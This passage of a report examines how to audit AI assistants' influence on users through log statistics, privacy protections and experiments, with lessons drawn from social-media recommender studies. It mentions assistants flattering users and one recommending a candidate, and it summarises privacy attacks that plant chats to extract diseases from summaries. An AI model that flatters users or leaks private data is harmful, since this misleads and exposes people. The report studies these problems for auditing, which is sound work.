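The assumed sensitivity is plausible. In a test, the first model kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe risk, so if the second caught 90% of those, the two together would catch about 80%.

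Nobody has measured the false-positive rate. Sharma and colleagues compared the larger model's ratings of seven traits with a person's on 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. But they deliberately included many severe cases, and 50 conversations are too few to reveal an error that occurs once in 2,000.

Many of the false alarms may be less serious cases. The classifier rated roughly 6,000 conversations as moderate for distorted beliefs. If all 750 false alarms in the example were also moderate, it would have overrated about one moderate case in nine. That rate is plausible, given that the classifier disagreed with a person on a quarter of ratings.

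The 0.048% is uncertain for a similar reason. The researchers looked for actual distortion only in the roughly 7,200 conversations where they had already found moderate or severe potential for it, and they found it in about 720. If they wrongly flagged 5% of the 7,200, false alarms would make up half of the result. Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for actual harm a lower bound because people who are misled often don't say so, but that is true only if the cases they missed outnumber the false alarms. The published 95% confidence interval, 0.045% to 0.052%, doesn't account for either kind of error.

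The best remedy is to have people read a random sample of flagged conversations, with the users' permission. If 34 of 100 were real cases, and assuming a sensitivity of 0.8, the true share would be 0.076% × 0.34 / 0.8, or about 0.032%, with a margin of error from about 0.02% to 0.04%. This would require much less reading than searching for errors among all conversations. However, it would not measure the sensitivity, and people who give permission may have had less troubling conversations than those who refuse.

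### One transcript at a time

Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts. They could see that a user believed in a conspiracy, but could not check earlier chats to find out whether the user had believed in it before the conversation. They also could not tell whether a user who seemed to accept bad advice returned later to say that it had gone wrong.

This limit is especially serious for a study of memory. If an assistant agrees with a user slightly more each month, every transcript may look harmless on its own.

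A rate per conversation also doesn't show how many people are affected. For example, if everyone had 100 conversations a month and 0.076% of all conversations were severe, scattering the severe ones at random would give about 7% of users at least one a month. If each affected user instead had 20 severe conversations, fewer than 0.4% of users would be affected, but they would be in much greater trouble. The study's data fit both cases, which would require different remedies from a provider.

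The researchers examined change over time only for the product as a whole. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for a limited period, they used more than 500,000 chats that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risk rose, most sharply around June 2025, including within the riskiest subjects. They could not determine why. Claude may have changed, users may have begun to confide in it more, or different people may have started giving ratings.

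Providers can technically follow people over time without reading their chats. Tamkin and colleagues report that when Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Microsoft has also allowed a longitudinal study of Bing Copilot conversations, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), in which models classified the chats inside secure systems. The researchers then analysed files containing only the classifiers' outputs and other measurements, and published figures that each covered more than 200 users. A provider could study memory similarly by storing a few scores for each account every month and publishing only averages.

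### Political questions before an election

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) used the system to find out how often conversations with Claude involve politics. In a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week, 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. About 0.01% asked Claude whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002% broke the company's rules on election integrity.

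The last two figures are based on very few conversations. Even if the whole sample was American, 0.01% is only 25 conversations and 0.002% is five. From sampling error alone, the true share for voting advice could plausibly be between about 0.006% and 0.015%, and this range doesn't account for classifier errors.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported one such request, in which Claude told a voter to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member, in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. These requests probably become more common as a vote approaches. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, ten times the share in the earlier sample. About one in 50 election conversations in that sample asked for a choice. If that proportion stayed the same, about 0.1%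 of all American conversations on Election Day asked for one.

The proportion may well have been higher in some races. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to weigh their options or decide for them in judicial elections and on ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests, so they are less able to resist a slanted answer.

An outside analysis, *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, also concluded that users mostly get information rather than recommendations, and that they seek more of it near elections. It used statistics Anthropic had published, so it can't be used to check whether Anthropic's models classified the chats correctly.

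An assistant can influence voters without recommending a candidate, so the rarity of voting advice is weak evidence about political influence. In Princeton's field audit, ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate, and memory affected the political slant of its answers most when they were about the news. In the log statistics, conversations about the news are part of the 5.75%. To show whether memory affects the answers in those conversations too, Anthropic would have to report their slant separately for people with memory on and off.

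### Three outside groups ask their own questions

A provider that publishes its own statistics also chooses which questions to study. In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a pilot in which three outside groups chose the questions instead: Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary Claude chats, while METR studied sessions with the programming tool Claude Code.

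The researchers could ask any question that a model can answer from one conversation, such as whether the assistant ever pushes back on the user. They first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the chats. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff then reviewed the final questions, and Anthropic ran the analysis itself. The researchers received counts, percentages and descriptions of groups, but no conversations.

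The contracts let Anthropic check the work for accuracy and for anything that could compromise users' privacy, reveal confidential business information or help people break its rules. The groups were otherwise free to publish unflattering results. Before the groups received their data, Anthropic staff read every description and changed or removed some, mostly ones that explained how users had got around safeguards. According to the appendix, the changed or removed descriptions accounted for 4.3% of conversations in Stanford's study, 3.9% in Oxford's and 3.0% in METR's. Anthropic also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had made them misleading.

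Stanford's group found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three quarters, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. Oxford's early results suggest that people were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. But friendly users may make Claude warmer, so the pattern does not show whether Claude influenced users or users influenced Claude. It also depends on a model's judgment of people's emotions, and the original tests of Clio give no accuracy figure for that. METR's preliminary results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

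The findings about how people use Claude are useful, but none of the three studies examined memory or changes in belief. The programme does not yet support studies that follow users over time. Anthropic also chose groups it already knew, paid for the analysis and had the final say over which data to share. The pilot shows that outsiders can use a company's logs to study their own questions, but it is not yet the kind of audit that a company might want to avoid.

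The hardest problem was wording the questions. Anthropic's staff refine a question many times over several weeks, but the outside groups could not, because each new set of results required another privacy review. Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on conversations with Claude, which are less casual and less creative. Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Providers could help by letting outsiders test their questions on chats that Claude users have agreed to share.

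### Statistics that would bear on memory

The simplest useful statistic would be a rate the provider already calculates, such as the share of answers that are sycophantic, broken down by how much the assistant has stored about the user. If the rate is 2% for people with no stored notes and 5% for people with more than a hundred, memory may be the cause. But people with many notes also use the assistant more and probably confide in it more, so the provider should at least compare conversations on the same subject.

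Reporting the rate by month of use would show whether answers change as an assistant collects more information about a user. The provider has to follow the same people from month to month, because some will stop using the product. Suppose half of new users get sycophantic answers 2% of the time and leave before the sixth month, while the other half get them 4% of the time and stay. The average rises from 3% in the first month to 4% in the sixth, although nothing has changed for any user. Among those who stayed, the rate is 4% in both months.

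The provider could avoid both problems by turning memory off for a random group of users and applying the same classifier to everyone's chats. If the classifier's error rates are the same in both groups, false alarms cancel when one group's rate is subtracted from the other's. With the error rates assumed earlier, observed rates of 0.076% without memory and 0.096% with it would correspond to true rates of 0.033% and 0.058%, an increase of 77% rather than the observed 26%.

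To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an auditor would need about 337,000 conversations per group, and somewhat more because one person's conversations resemble each other. A field audit couldn't collect nearly that many, but Sharma and colleagues analysed more conversations from a single week than both groups together would need. The auditor would still have to check that the classifier doesn't make more mistakes on personalized answers, as with the AI judges in a field audit.

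A provider could also measure memory's effect without changing anyone's settings. It could take a random sample of real questions, have the model answer each one again with and without the stored information, and use a classifier to compare the answers. Having the model answer twice in each condition would show how much its answers vary by chance. The test would be as controlled as a simulation but would use real users' questions. It could measure the effect only on single answers, not on whole conversations, because a different answer would have led the user to write something else next.

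All these statistics describe exposure, or at most what users choose to reveal in a chat. To measure influence, the provider would still need to survey users with memory on and off. It could link their answers to the classifier's scores inside a clean room, much as OpenAI's researchers did with employment and education data.

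## How much privacy the statistics protect, and at what cost

To measure how an assistant has changed someone, a researcher needs to know what the person believed at the start, what the assistant remembered and said, and what the person believed months later. Linking this information creates a highly sensitive record. A single transcript may reveal an illness, but a linked record may also reveal how the person came to fear it and whose advice they stopped taking. Sharma and colleagues could not link one person's chats because of privacy rules, and without such links researchers cannot follow influence over time.

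Removing names is not enough to protect privacy. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 anonymized interviews about people's views of AI. Northeastern University (2026) reported that Tianshi Li, a professor there, de-anonymized some of them with an off-the-shelf language model. Statistics about large groups reveal much less about individuals than interviews do, but they can still reveal something.

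### Tests of informal protections

Clio's privacy safeguards offer no formal guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could defeat all the safeguards at once. They ran a local copy of Clio on public chats and added invented medical chats as targets. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, could add chats to the data, and tried to learn the target's disease from the published descriptions.

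When the copy used Qwen models, the attacker named a disease for 65% of the targets and was right 98% of the time. When it used Claude models, for which Anthropic designed Clio's instructions, the attacker named a disease for only 17% of the targets but was always right. Guessing from the known facts alone would have been right for less than a quarter of the same people.

These runs covered only about 1,000 chats each, and larger samples gave better protection. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of targets exposed fell from 26% among 1,000 chats to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The model that checks descriptions for privacy flagged none of the 163 that had revealed a disease, and it gave more than half of them its best score.

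Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, measured a simpler kind of leak by planting made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the summaries quoted example chats, they exposed a planted string in 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Mehta then dropped groups with fewer than 25 conversations and masked anything that looked like an identifier. The leaks stopped, but the number of published groups fell 41%, from 54 to 32.

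The masking software had patterns for the planted strings, so the perfect result is weaker evidence of privacy than it seems. The software would not have recognized a description such as "an elderly man with a kidney infection", which is closer to what Annamalai and colleagues extracted.

### Two views of the attacker

When Annamalai and colleagues reported their results, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access to Clio. In August 2026, Anthropic published the outcome of a privacy audit of the data from its pilot with outside researchers. For the audit, the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the published group descriptions.

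According to Anthropic, the lab did not identify anyone, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project whose distinctive wording remained in the group's description. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation because many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially.

The two results are compatible because the auditors worked only from published data, whereas the attacker in *CLIOPATRA* also planted chats. Anthropic considers planting possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It announces the sampling period only after a study, so an outsider would not know when to plant chats or what the researchers were asking. The planted chats would also have to be selected in the random sample. If a study sampled one conversation in a thousand, an attacker who needed 50 planted chats in the sample would have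 to submit about 50,000, and the target's chat would still have only a one in a thousand chance of being included.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance and plant chats to match. Anthropic's threat model covers an outsider who plants chats without knowing the design, and a malicious researcher who knows the design but can only try to abuse the questions. It does not cover someone who knows the design and also plants chats. Anthropic could largely close this gap by finalizing each design and then sampling from a randomly chosen earlier period, when nobody could have known what to plant.

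A post on the privacy blog *Ted is writing things* suggests that Clio may not need formal guarantees in practice, partly because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. That reason does not apply to the pilot, whose group descriptions are public. The audit's result also would not apply to a study of influence. Anthropic dismisses the risk of combining several studies because each uses a separate sample from a different period, and says it would reconsider if it supported research that follows people over time.

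### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result, whatever else they know and however many chats they plant. The publisher adds random noise, so that the result would have been almost as likely without that person's data. A procedure M meets the standard if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data and any set of results E,

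Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

The smaller the number ε (epsilon), the stronger the privacy protection. The other number, δ, is a tiny allowance for exceptions and is zero in the examples below. At ε = 1, one person's data can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. An attacker who starts 50% sure that someone was among the people counted could become at most 73% sure. At ε = 0.1 the limit would be 52%, and at ε = 5 it would be over 99%.

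A company that describes its statistics as "differentially private" reveals little about how well they protect privacy unless it also states ε and what counts as one person's data. NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidelines to help organizations judge such claims.

Suppose 760 of a million users had a severe conversation last month, and the provider wants to publish this number at ε = 1. Adding or removing one user changes the count by at most 1, so the provider can add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 users. The published figure will be within three users of the true count 95% of the time. The noise reduces accuracy very little, since the count would already vary by about 28 between random samples of a million users.

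That method requires the provider to hold the true answers. If users do not trust the provider with them, each person's device can add noise before sending anything. At ε = 1, the device sends the true yes or no with a probability of 73% and the opposite with a probability of 27%. The provider can correct for the false answers on average:

estimated number affected = (yes reports − 0.269 × users) / 0.462

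With 760 affected users, the provider would expect about 269,290 yes reports, compared with 268,940 if nobody were affected. But the number of yes reports varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 443. After the correction, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 960 users, which is too large to reliably distinguish 760 affected users from none.

Talwar, Jina and colleagues at Apple (2023) describe this as a general trade-off, in which adding noise on the device requires little trust but provably limits how useful the results can be. A very large provider could partly compensate for the noise by including more users. With about 12.5 million users, it would have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 0.076% from zero, but most subgroups of interest are much smaller.

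### Many chats and many reports

A privacy guarantee for each chat is much weaker than one for each person. In the ChatGPT exports that Zaman and Hoque collected, the median user had 75 chats. If one chat can change the odds of a result by a factor of e, 75 chats can change them by a factor of up to e^75, a number with 33 digits. Someone who discusses the same illness every week needs protection for all of those chats together.

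One solution is to count affected users instead of affected chats, so that each person changes the total by at most 1, however often they use the assistant. Another is to cap each person's total contribution. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) adds up everything a user contributes, scales it down if it exceeds a fixed limit, then adds noise in proportion to that limit. Both solutions protect people in the published figures, but they require software to link each person's chats before publication.

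Repeated reports also weaken the protection, because their values of ε add up. If the provider publishes its count every month at ε = 1, the total for the year is 12, which allows a factor of about 163,000. To keep the year's total at 1, the provider has to use ε = 1/12 for each report, which raises the standard deviation of the noise from 1.4 to 17 users. That is still small compared with 760.

If an auditor asked 20 such questions a month, each of the year's 240 figures would have noise of about 340 users, nearly half the signal. Methods that accept a small δ need less noise for so many figures, but the number of figures they can support is also limited. Privacy researchers call the total privacy loss permitted a privacy budget, and an auditor has to decide early which questions to use it for.

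### What Urania loses

Counts are easy to protect, but Clio also produces descriptions of topics that nobody listed in advance. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a differentially private system at Google to produce such descriptions. It summarizes and groups chats much as Clio does, but adds noise to the grouping so that no single chat can determine where a group's centre lies. It then adds noise to each group's size and drops groups that seem too small.

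For a sample of chats in each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords per chat from a list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword totals and passes the most frequent keywords to another model, which writes the description. That model receives no chats, so it cannot repeat a private detail from one, even if an attacker has planted instructions to do so.

Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified version of Clio on the same public chats. Without noise, Urania covered 91% of the topics that the simplified Clio found. In the weakest private setting, where the ε values for Urania's separate steps add up to 17, it covered 72%. Coverage fell to 46% when the total was 14, to 27% when it was 8, and to 8% when it was 5. Between the weakest and strongest private settings, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300.

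Liu and colleagues call their strongest setting "high privacy", but its ε of 5 still allows one chat to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 148. The guarantee covers each chat separately, and they leave protection for all of a user's chats to future work. They also could not tell which topics disappeared. Small topics are the most likely to have been lost, and these may include the rare harms that an auditor is looking for.

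An AI judge preferred Urania's summaries to the Clio-like ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons. But both kinds summarized the original chats poorly, scoring below 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Larger samples help because the noise does not grow with the number of chats. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses...*, applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations and obtained about 800 groups at a total ε of at most 0.04. At that level, a single conversation can change the odds of any result by about 4%. Someone with 25 conversations in the sample would still be protected at ε = 1. But the groups contained roughly 2,600 conversations on average, and the study dropped any with fewer than 50. It could not measure what it had missed because nobody looked at the chats.

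A weak formal guarantee can still protect people better than an AI checker. In a worst-case test of Urania at ε = 25, the attack from *CLIOPATRA* was right in only 15% to 51% of the cases where it named a disease, depending on the models. Against Clio, which uses an AI checker, it was right every time. The guarantee is almost meaningless at ε = 25, because it allows one record to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to 72 billion, but the noise often put an unrelated disease in the description. At ε = 50, the attack was right 58% to 100% of the time.

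### Keeping the raw data from the company

Differential privacy protects people from readers of the published results, but not from a company that holds the raw data. Secure hardware called a trusted execution environment addresses this second risk. It is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner should not be able to read what is inside. Outsiders can also verify which program it is running.

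Google uses this hardware for Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on its Pixel phones. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes the process for people who have agreed to help improve the app. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service, which also runs in secure hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs. A small AI model then sorts the transcript into a topic such as "business meeting", and Google receives only the total for each topic, with noise added. The programs are open source, so outsiders can check them.

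Lagzdin and Ramage give the protection as ε = 1 for each user. But the technical paper, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), explains that the system treats each upload as a separate unit, so protecting a user for a week requires scheduling the uploads carefully. The two descriptions agree only if each phone uploads once per reporting period. The key service limits how often anyone can use an upload, which prevents a company from quietly exceeding the privacy budget.

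Even with secure hardware, an attacker may be able to infer private data from how long a program runs or how it accesses memory, and researchers regularly find new leaks of this kind. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) therefore adds a second defence, secure aggregation, which lets a server decrypt a total but not the individual numbers that make it up.

In a much simplified version, three phones hold the values 1, 0 and 1. They add secret keys of 417, 902 and 358, so the server receives 418, 902 and 359, which add up to 1,679. If the server learns only that the keys add up to 1,677, it can work out that the total is 2 but not which phone reported what. In the real system, small committees of phones help decrypt the total, which already includes noise for differential privacy. Google is adopting the system for SafetyCore, the Android service that detects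 unwanted content on phones.

An AI assistant is a harder case than a phone app because the provider usually has to process chats on its own servers to respond. Secure hardware could keep staff from seeing a person's chats linked to their survey answers, and it would let an auditor verify that the provider had run the agreed analysis, but it would not hide chats the provider already stores.

### A design for measuring influence

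These methods can measure influence without giving anyone access to a linked record. A provider would first recruit a panel of users who explicitly agree to the linking. Anthropic's terms for its interview studies already allow it to combine people's answers with summaries of their Claude use and to analyse one person's answers across several studies. As in a field audit, the volunteers on the panel may differ from other users.

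The provider would then turn memory off for a random half of the panel for a year and survey everyone at the start and every three months. Secure hardware would link the surveys to a few scores for each person's chats, such as how often the assistant was sycophantic, and release only the differences between the two groups.

The auditor should fix the questions, the subgroups and the privacy budget before the study starts. Fixed questions make the results comparable over time. As Razeghi notes, Urania rebuilds its groups from each new set of chats, so a group in March may have no counterpart in June. Google's system lets analysts change the question they put to the model, because its privacy guarantee does not depend on the question. An audit should not allow this, because the provider could reword the question until the result looks good.

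Suppose the panel has 100,000 members, and each person's change in belief counts for at most 20 points in either direction. The noise in a published difference is then

standard deviation = √2 × 20 × k / (ε × n)

where n is the planned number of people per group, k is the number of results that use each person's data, and ε is the budget for the year. Two questions asked four times, with results for the whole panel and for two ways of dividing it into subgroups, make k = 24. Each way of dividing the panel counts only once, however many subgroups it has, because nobody belongs to two of them.

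The table assumes that ε = 1 and that changes in belief have a standard deviation of 10 points. Its last column shows how many people per group would be needed for the same precision without privacy noise.

| People per group | Error from chance (points) | Privacy noise (points) | Equivalent number without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (whole panel) | 0.06 | 0.01 | 47,800 |
| 5,000 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 3,400 |
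| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 300 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 3.39 | 16 |

The noise added for privacy barely affects estimates for the whole panel, but it makes an estimate from a group of 200 people only as precise as one from 16 people without the noise. As a group grows, sampling error shrinks with the square root of its size, while the noise shrinks in direct proportion to its size, so the noise is much larger relative to sampling error in small groups. The cap on each person's contribution also hides some harm, because a 60-point drop in someone's confidence counts the same as a 20-point drop.

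The provider should publish such a table with the results, so that nobody mistakes a noisy estimate near zero for evidence of safety. The provider can also recruit more people from the groups most at risk. In the earlier example of distressed users, a trial needed about 460 people per group to detect an average loss of 0.184 SD. With this much noise, it would need about 1,290. If the provider asked fewer questions, so that each person's data went into six results instead of 24, about 600 per group would be enough.

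## What audits of recommender systems taught

Social media companies personalized what people see long before AI assistants had memory. A recommender system, the software that chooses and orders posts or videos for each user, gives everyone a different feed, so researchers had to measure its influence without a standard product to test. Some of their methods would work for assistants, but others depend on features that assistants lack, such as public posts.

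### Why switching an algorithm off does not undo it

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered these posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

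Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Assigning feeds at random therefore let the researchers measure both the effect of turning the algorithm on, among 1,206 people who had used the chronological feed, and the effect of turning it off, among 3,759 who had used the algorithmic feed.

Turning the algorithm on moved an overall index of views on policy and current events by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, people became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Turning it off changed the index by 0.02 SD, which could easily be chance. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

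A significant effect in one group and an insignificant effect in another do not prove that the effects differ, but comparing them directly shows a clear difference here. If turning the algorithm off reversed the effect of turning it on, the two changes would add up to about zero. Instead, they add up to 0.14 SD in a conservative direction, nearly three times the standard error of that sum.

Gauthier and colleagues trace much of this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed the same users 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts and 58% fewer posts from news organizations. People who had turned the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative political activists, and their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left the chronological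 setting. Turning the algorithm off again would therefore not have removed those posts.

This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the feed data come from only 599 people who ran a browser extension at the end of the experiment. The two groups also differed beforehand, since people on the chronological feed had chosen it. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not change the result, but a trait such as a desire for control could affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to it.

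An assistant's memory resembles a list of followed accounts, because it builds up through use and affects what the user sees later. But turning memory off withholds the stored notes, whereas turning off X's algorithm left the list of followed accounts in place. Turning off the algorithm is more like changing an assistant's model while keeping its memory. Suppose an update makes an assistant flatter its users, and the assistant stores a note that a user has made a breakthrough in physics. If the provider withdraws the update but keeps the note, the restored model will still read it in later chats.

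An auditor could measure what remains much as Gauthier and colleagues did. If the provider had released the update to a random group, the auditor could ask the restored model the same questions with notes from people who had the update and with notes from people who did not. The auditor could then compare the answers, with the notes as the only systematic difference.

The X experiment also supports using new users to test the effect of turning memory on, because people who have deliberately turned it off may be as unusual as the people who used X's chronological feed.

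### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found almost no political effects. Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with 17 outside academics to study the 2020 US presidential election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one experiment, in which a random group of consenting users got a chronological feed from September 24 to December 23.

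*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the change had large effects on exposure. On Facebook, posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of what people saw. Uncivil content fell by almost half, while content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. Yet polarization, political knowledge and participation did not measurably change.

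Other experiments in the project had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users had no measurable effect on eight attitudes. Removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarization, knowledge or turnout either, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*.

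These results are good reason to doubt that any one of these features was strongly polarizing people in late 2020. They are weaker evidence about how feeds had affected people over the years, because participants had already been using the algorithmic feed. The X experiment would also have found no political effect if it had only tested turning the algorithm off. Participants were also unusual. In an experiment that removed reshared posts, 1.3% of those who saw the invitation agreed to take part, and the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user in the United States.

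A further problem emerged a year after publication. Around the election, Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed to limit false claims of voter fraud and other harmful content. The control group in the chronological-feed experiment therefore did not have Facebook's ordinary algorithm throughout, and Guess and colleagues had not reported the changes. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used separate data on news links to estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.

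Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could explain only part of this gap. The experiment ran for 40 days before the election and 51 days from election day onward. If the changes lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24% in the second period only, they lowered its average over the whole experiment by about 13%. Without them, the share would have been 0.591 / 0.865, or 68%, of the chronological feed's, so it would still have been 32% lower.

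The true figure could be higher or lower. Bagchi and colleagues defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge in misinformation after the election may have hidden part of the changes' effect. The timing of the changes is also uncertain. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a leaked congressional memo that covers only 12 of the 63 changes. Some of these 12 reduced a post's distribution in proportion to how likely the software rated it to break the rules. Meta ended several around the start of December, while the experiment was still running. The study's researchers stand by their results, but nobody can test whether the ordinary algorithm would have affected attitudes differently.

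Guess and colleagues registered their methods in advance, so they could not choose an analysis to suit the results, but Meta did not have to declare changes to its feed. In a trial of an assistant, the auditor should therefore put a fixed set of questions to the baseline product every day rather than rely only on the provider's log of changes.

That independent check matters more for assistants than it did for Facebook. Bagchi and colleagues found the problem because Meta had given researchers a separate dataset of widely shared links. Conversations with an assistant are private, so outsiders would have no comparable record for checking a company's experiment afterward.

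Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that it did not pay the academics in its 2020 US election research partnership and that they had full independence. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project, judged the research rigorous but called it "independence by permission". In Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he explained why he did not consider it a model for future collaborations. Iyer quotes his view that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

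According to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*, Meta's Nick Clegg wrote that the experiments added to evidence that key features of the company's platforms do not, on their own, cause harmful polarization. Some of the academics disagreed with Meta's account. Even a null result that is reported honestly can be used to support a broader claim than the experiment tested.

Working without the company also has drawbacks. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely mostly on participants' own reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned feed, and 85% said they had always or most of the time. Their sample was also too small to compare subgroups reliably. Outsiders could run a similar trial with an assistant's memory setting, but only the provider could tell them how often memory had affected an answer.

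### What YouTube would show someone who never chose

Critics say YouTube's recommendations lead viewers toward extremism. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 100,000 sock puppets. Each watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, from very left to very right, for 30 seconds per video. The researchers then recorded each puppet's homepage and had it follow YouTube's "up next" recommendations for 20 steps.

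The recommendations strongly matched the training. A very-right puppet's first homepage recommendation was also very right 65.5% of the time, and a very-left puppet's was also very left 58.0% of the time. But the recommendations hardly became more extreme along the trail. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average slant of the very-right puppets' like-minded videos rose only from 0.77 to 0.79.

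Conspiratorial, extremist and otherwise problematic channels made up at most 2.5% of recommendations, yet up to 40% of the very-right sock puppet accounts encountered at least one such channel. A low rate per recommendation can produce this much exposure. If each of 20 recommendations has an independent 2.5% chance of coming from such a channel, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Similarly, a problem that appears at a low rate in an assistant's conversation logs can still affect many people.

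These results describe what YouTube offered to puppets that always accepted the next video. They do not show how much partisan content YouTube causes a person to watch, because a real person with the same history might have found even more of it without recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans to compare what YouTube recommends with what people choose themselves.

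In the main experiment, four bots first watched the same 60 videos from one real person's history, so YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos that the person had actually watched. The others followed recommendations, by taking the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. For each person, the researchers calculated

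preference = partisanship of the person's own path − partisanship of the recommended path

The difference was small for people who mostly watched centrist videos, but the recommended paths were clearly less partisan for heavy viewers of far-right videos. Because far-right histories made up only 1.12% of the total, the researchers oversampled them. They conclude that recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect.

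That conclusion goes somewhat further than the design allows, because YouTube was already making recommendations when the real person chose those videos. The experiment shows that always accepting recommendations leads to less partisan viewing than the person's actual behaviour, but not what the person would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything. Recommendations can influence people's own choices, as in the X experiment, where the algorithm changed which accounts people chose to follow.

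Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured influence directly in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four studies with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants could choose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some people got three recommendations on the same side as the video and one on the other, while others got two from each side. The slanted version changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so longer exposure could still have an effect. Recommendations could also still affect a small group of vulnerable people.

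Auditors using simulated viewers can therefore find a strong tendency in a system that has little short-term effect on its users. The same could be true of audits that use simulated users of an assistant, but the small effects on YouTube are weak evidence that an assistant's effects would also be small. A recommender only selects from videos that other people have made, whereas an assistant can write an argument for one person and answer their objections. In the eight-week trial on universal basic income, a single open conversation with a chatbot moved attitudes by 0.36 SD.

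Auditors could also borrow the first half of the bot experiment by training several assistant accounts with the same donated conversations. The second half is harder to copy because a bot can keep watching a person's videos whatever YouTube recommends, but a person's next message to an assistant responds to its last answer. Auditors could therefore replay only the opening messages of later chats, which depend less on earlier answers.

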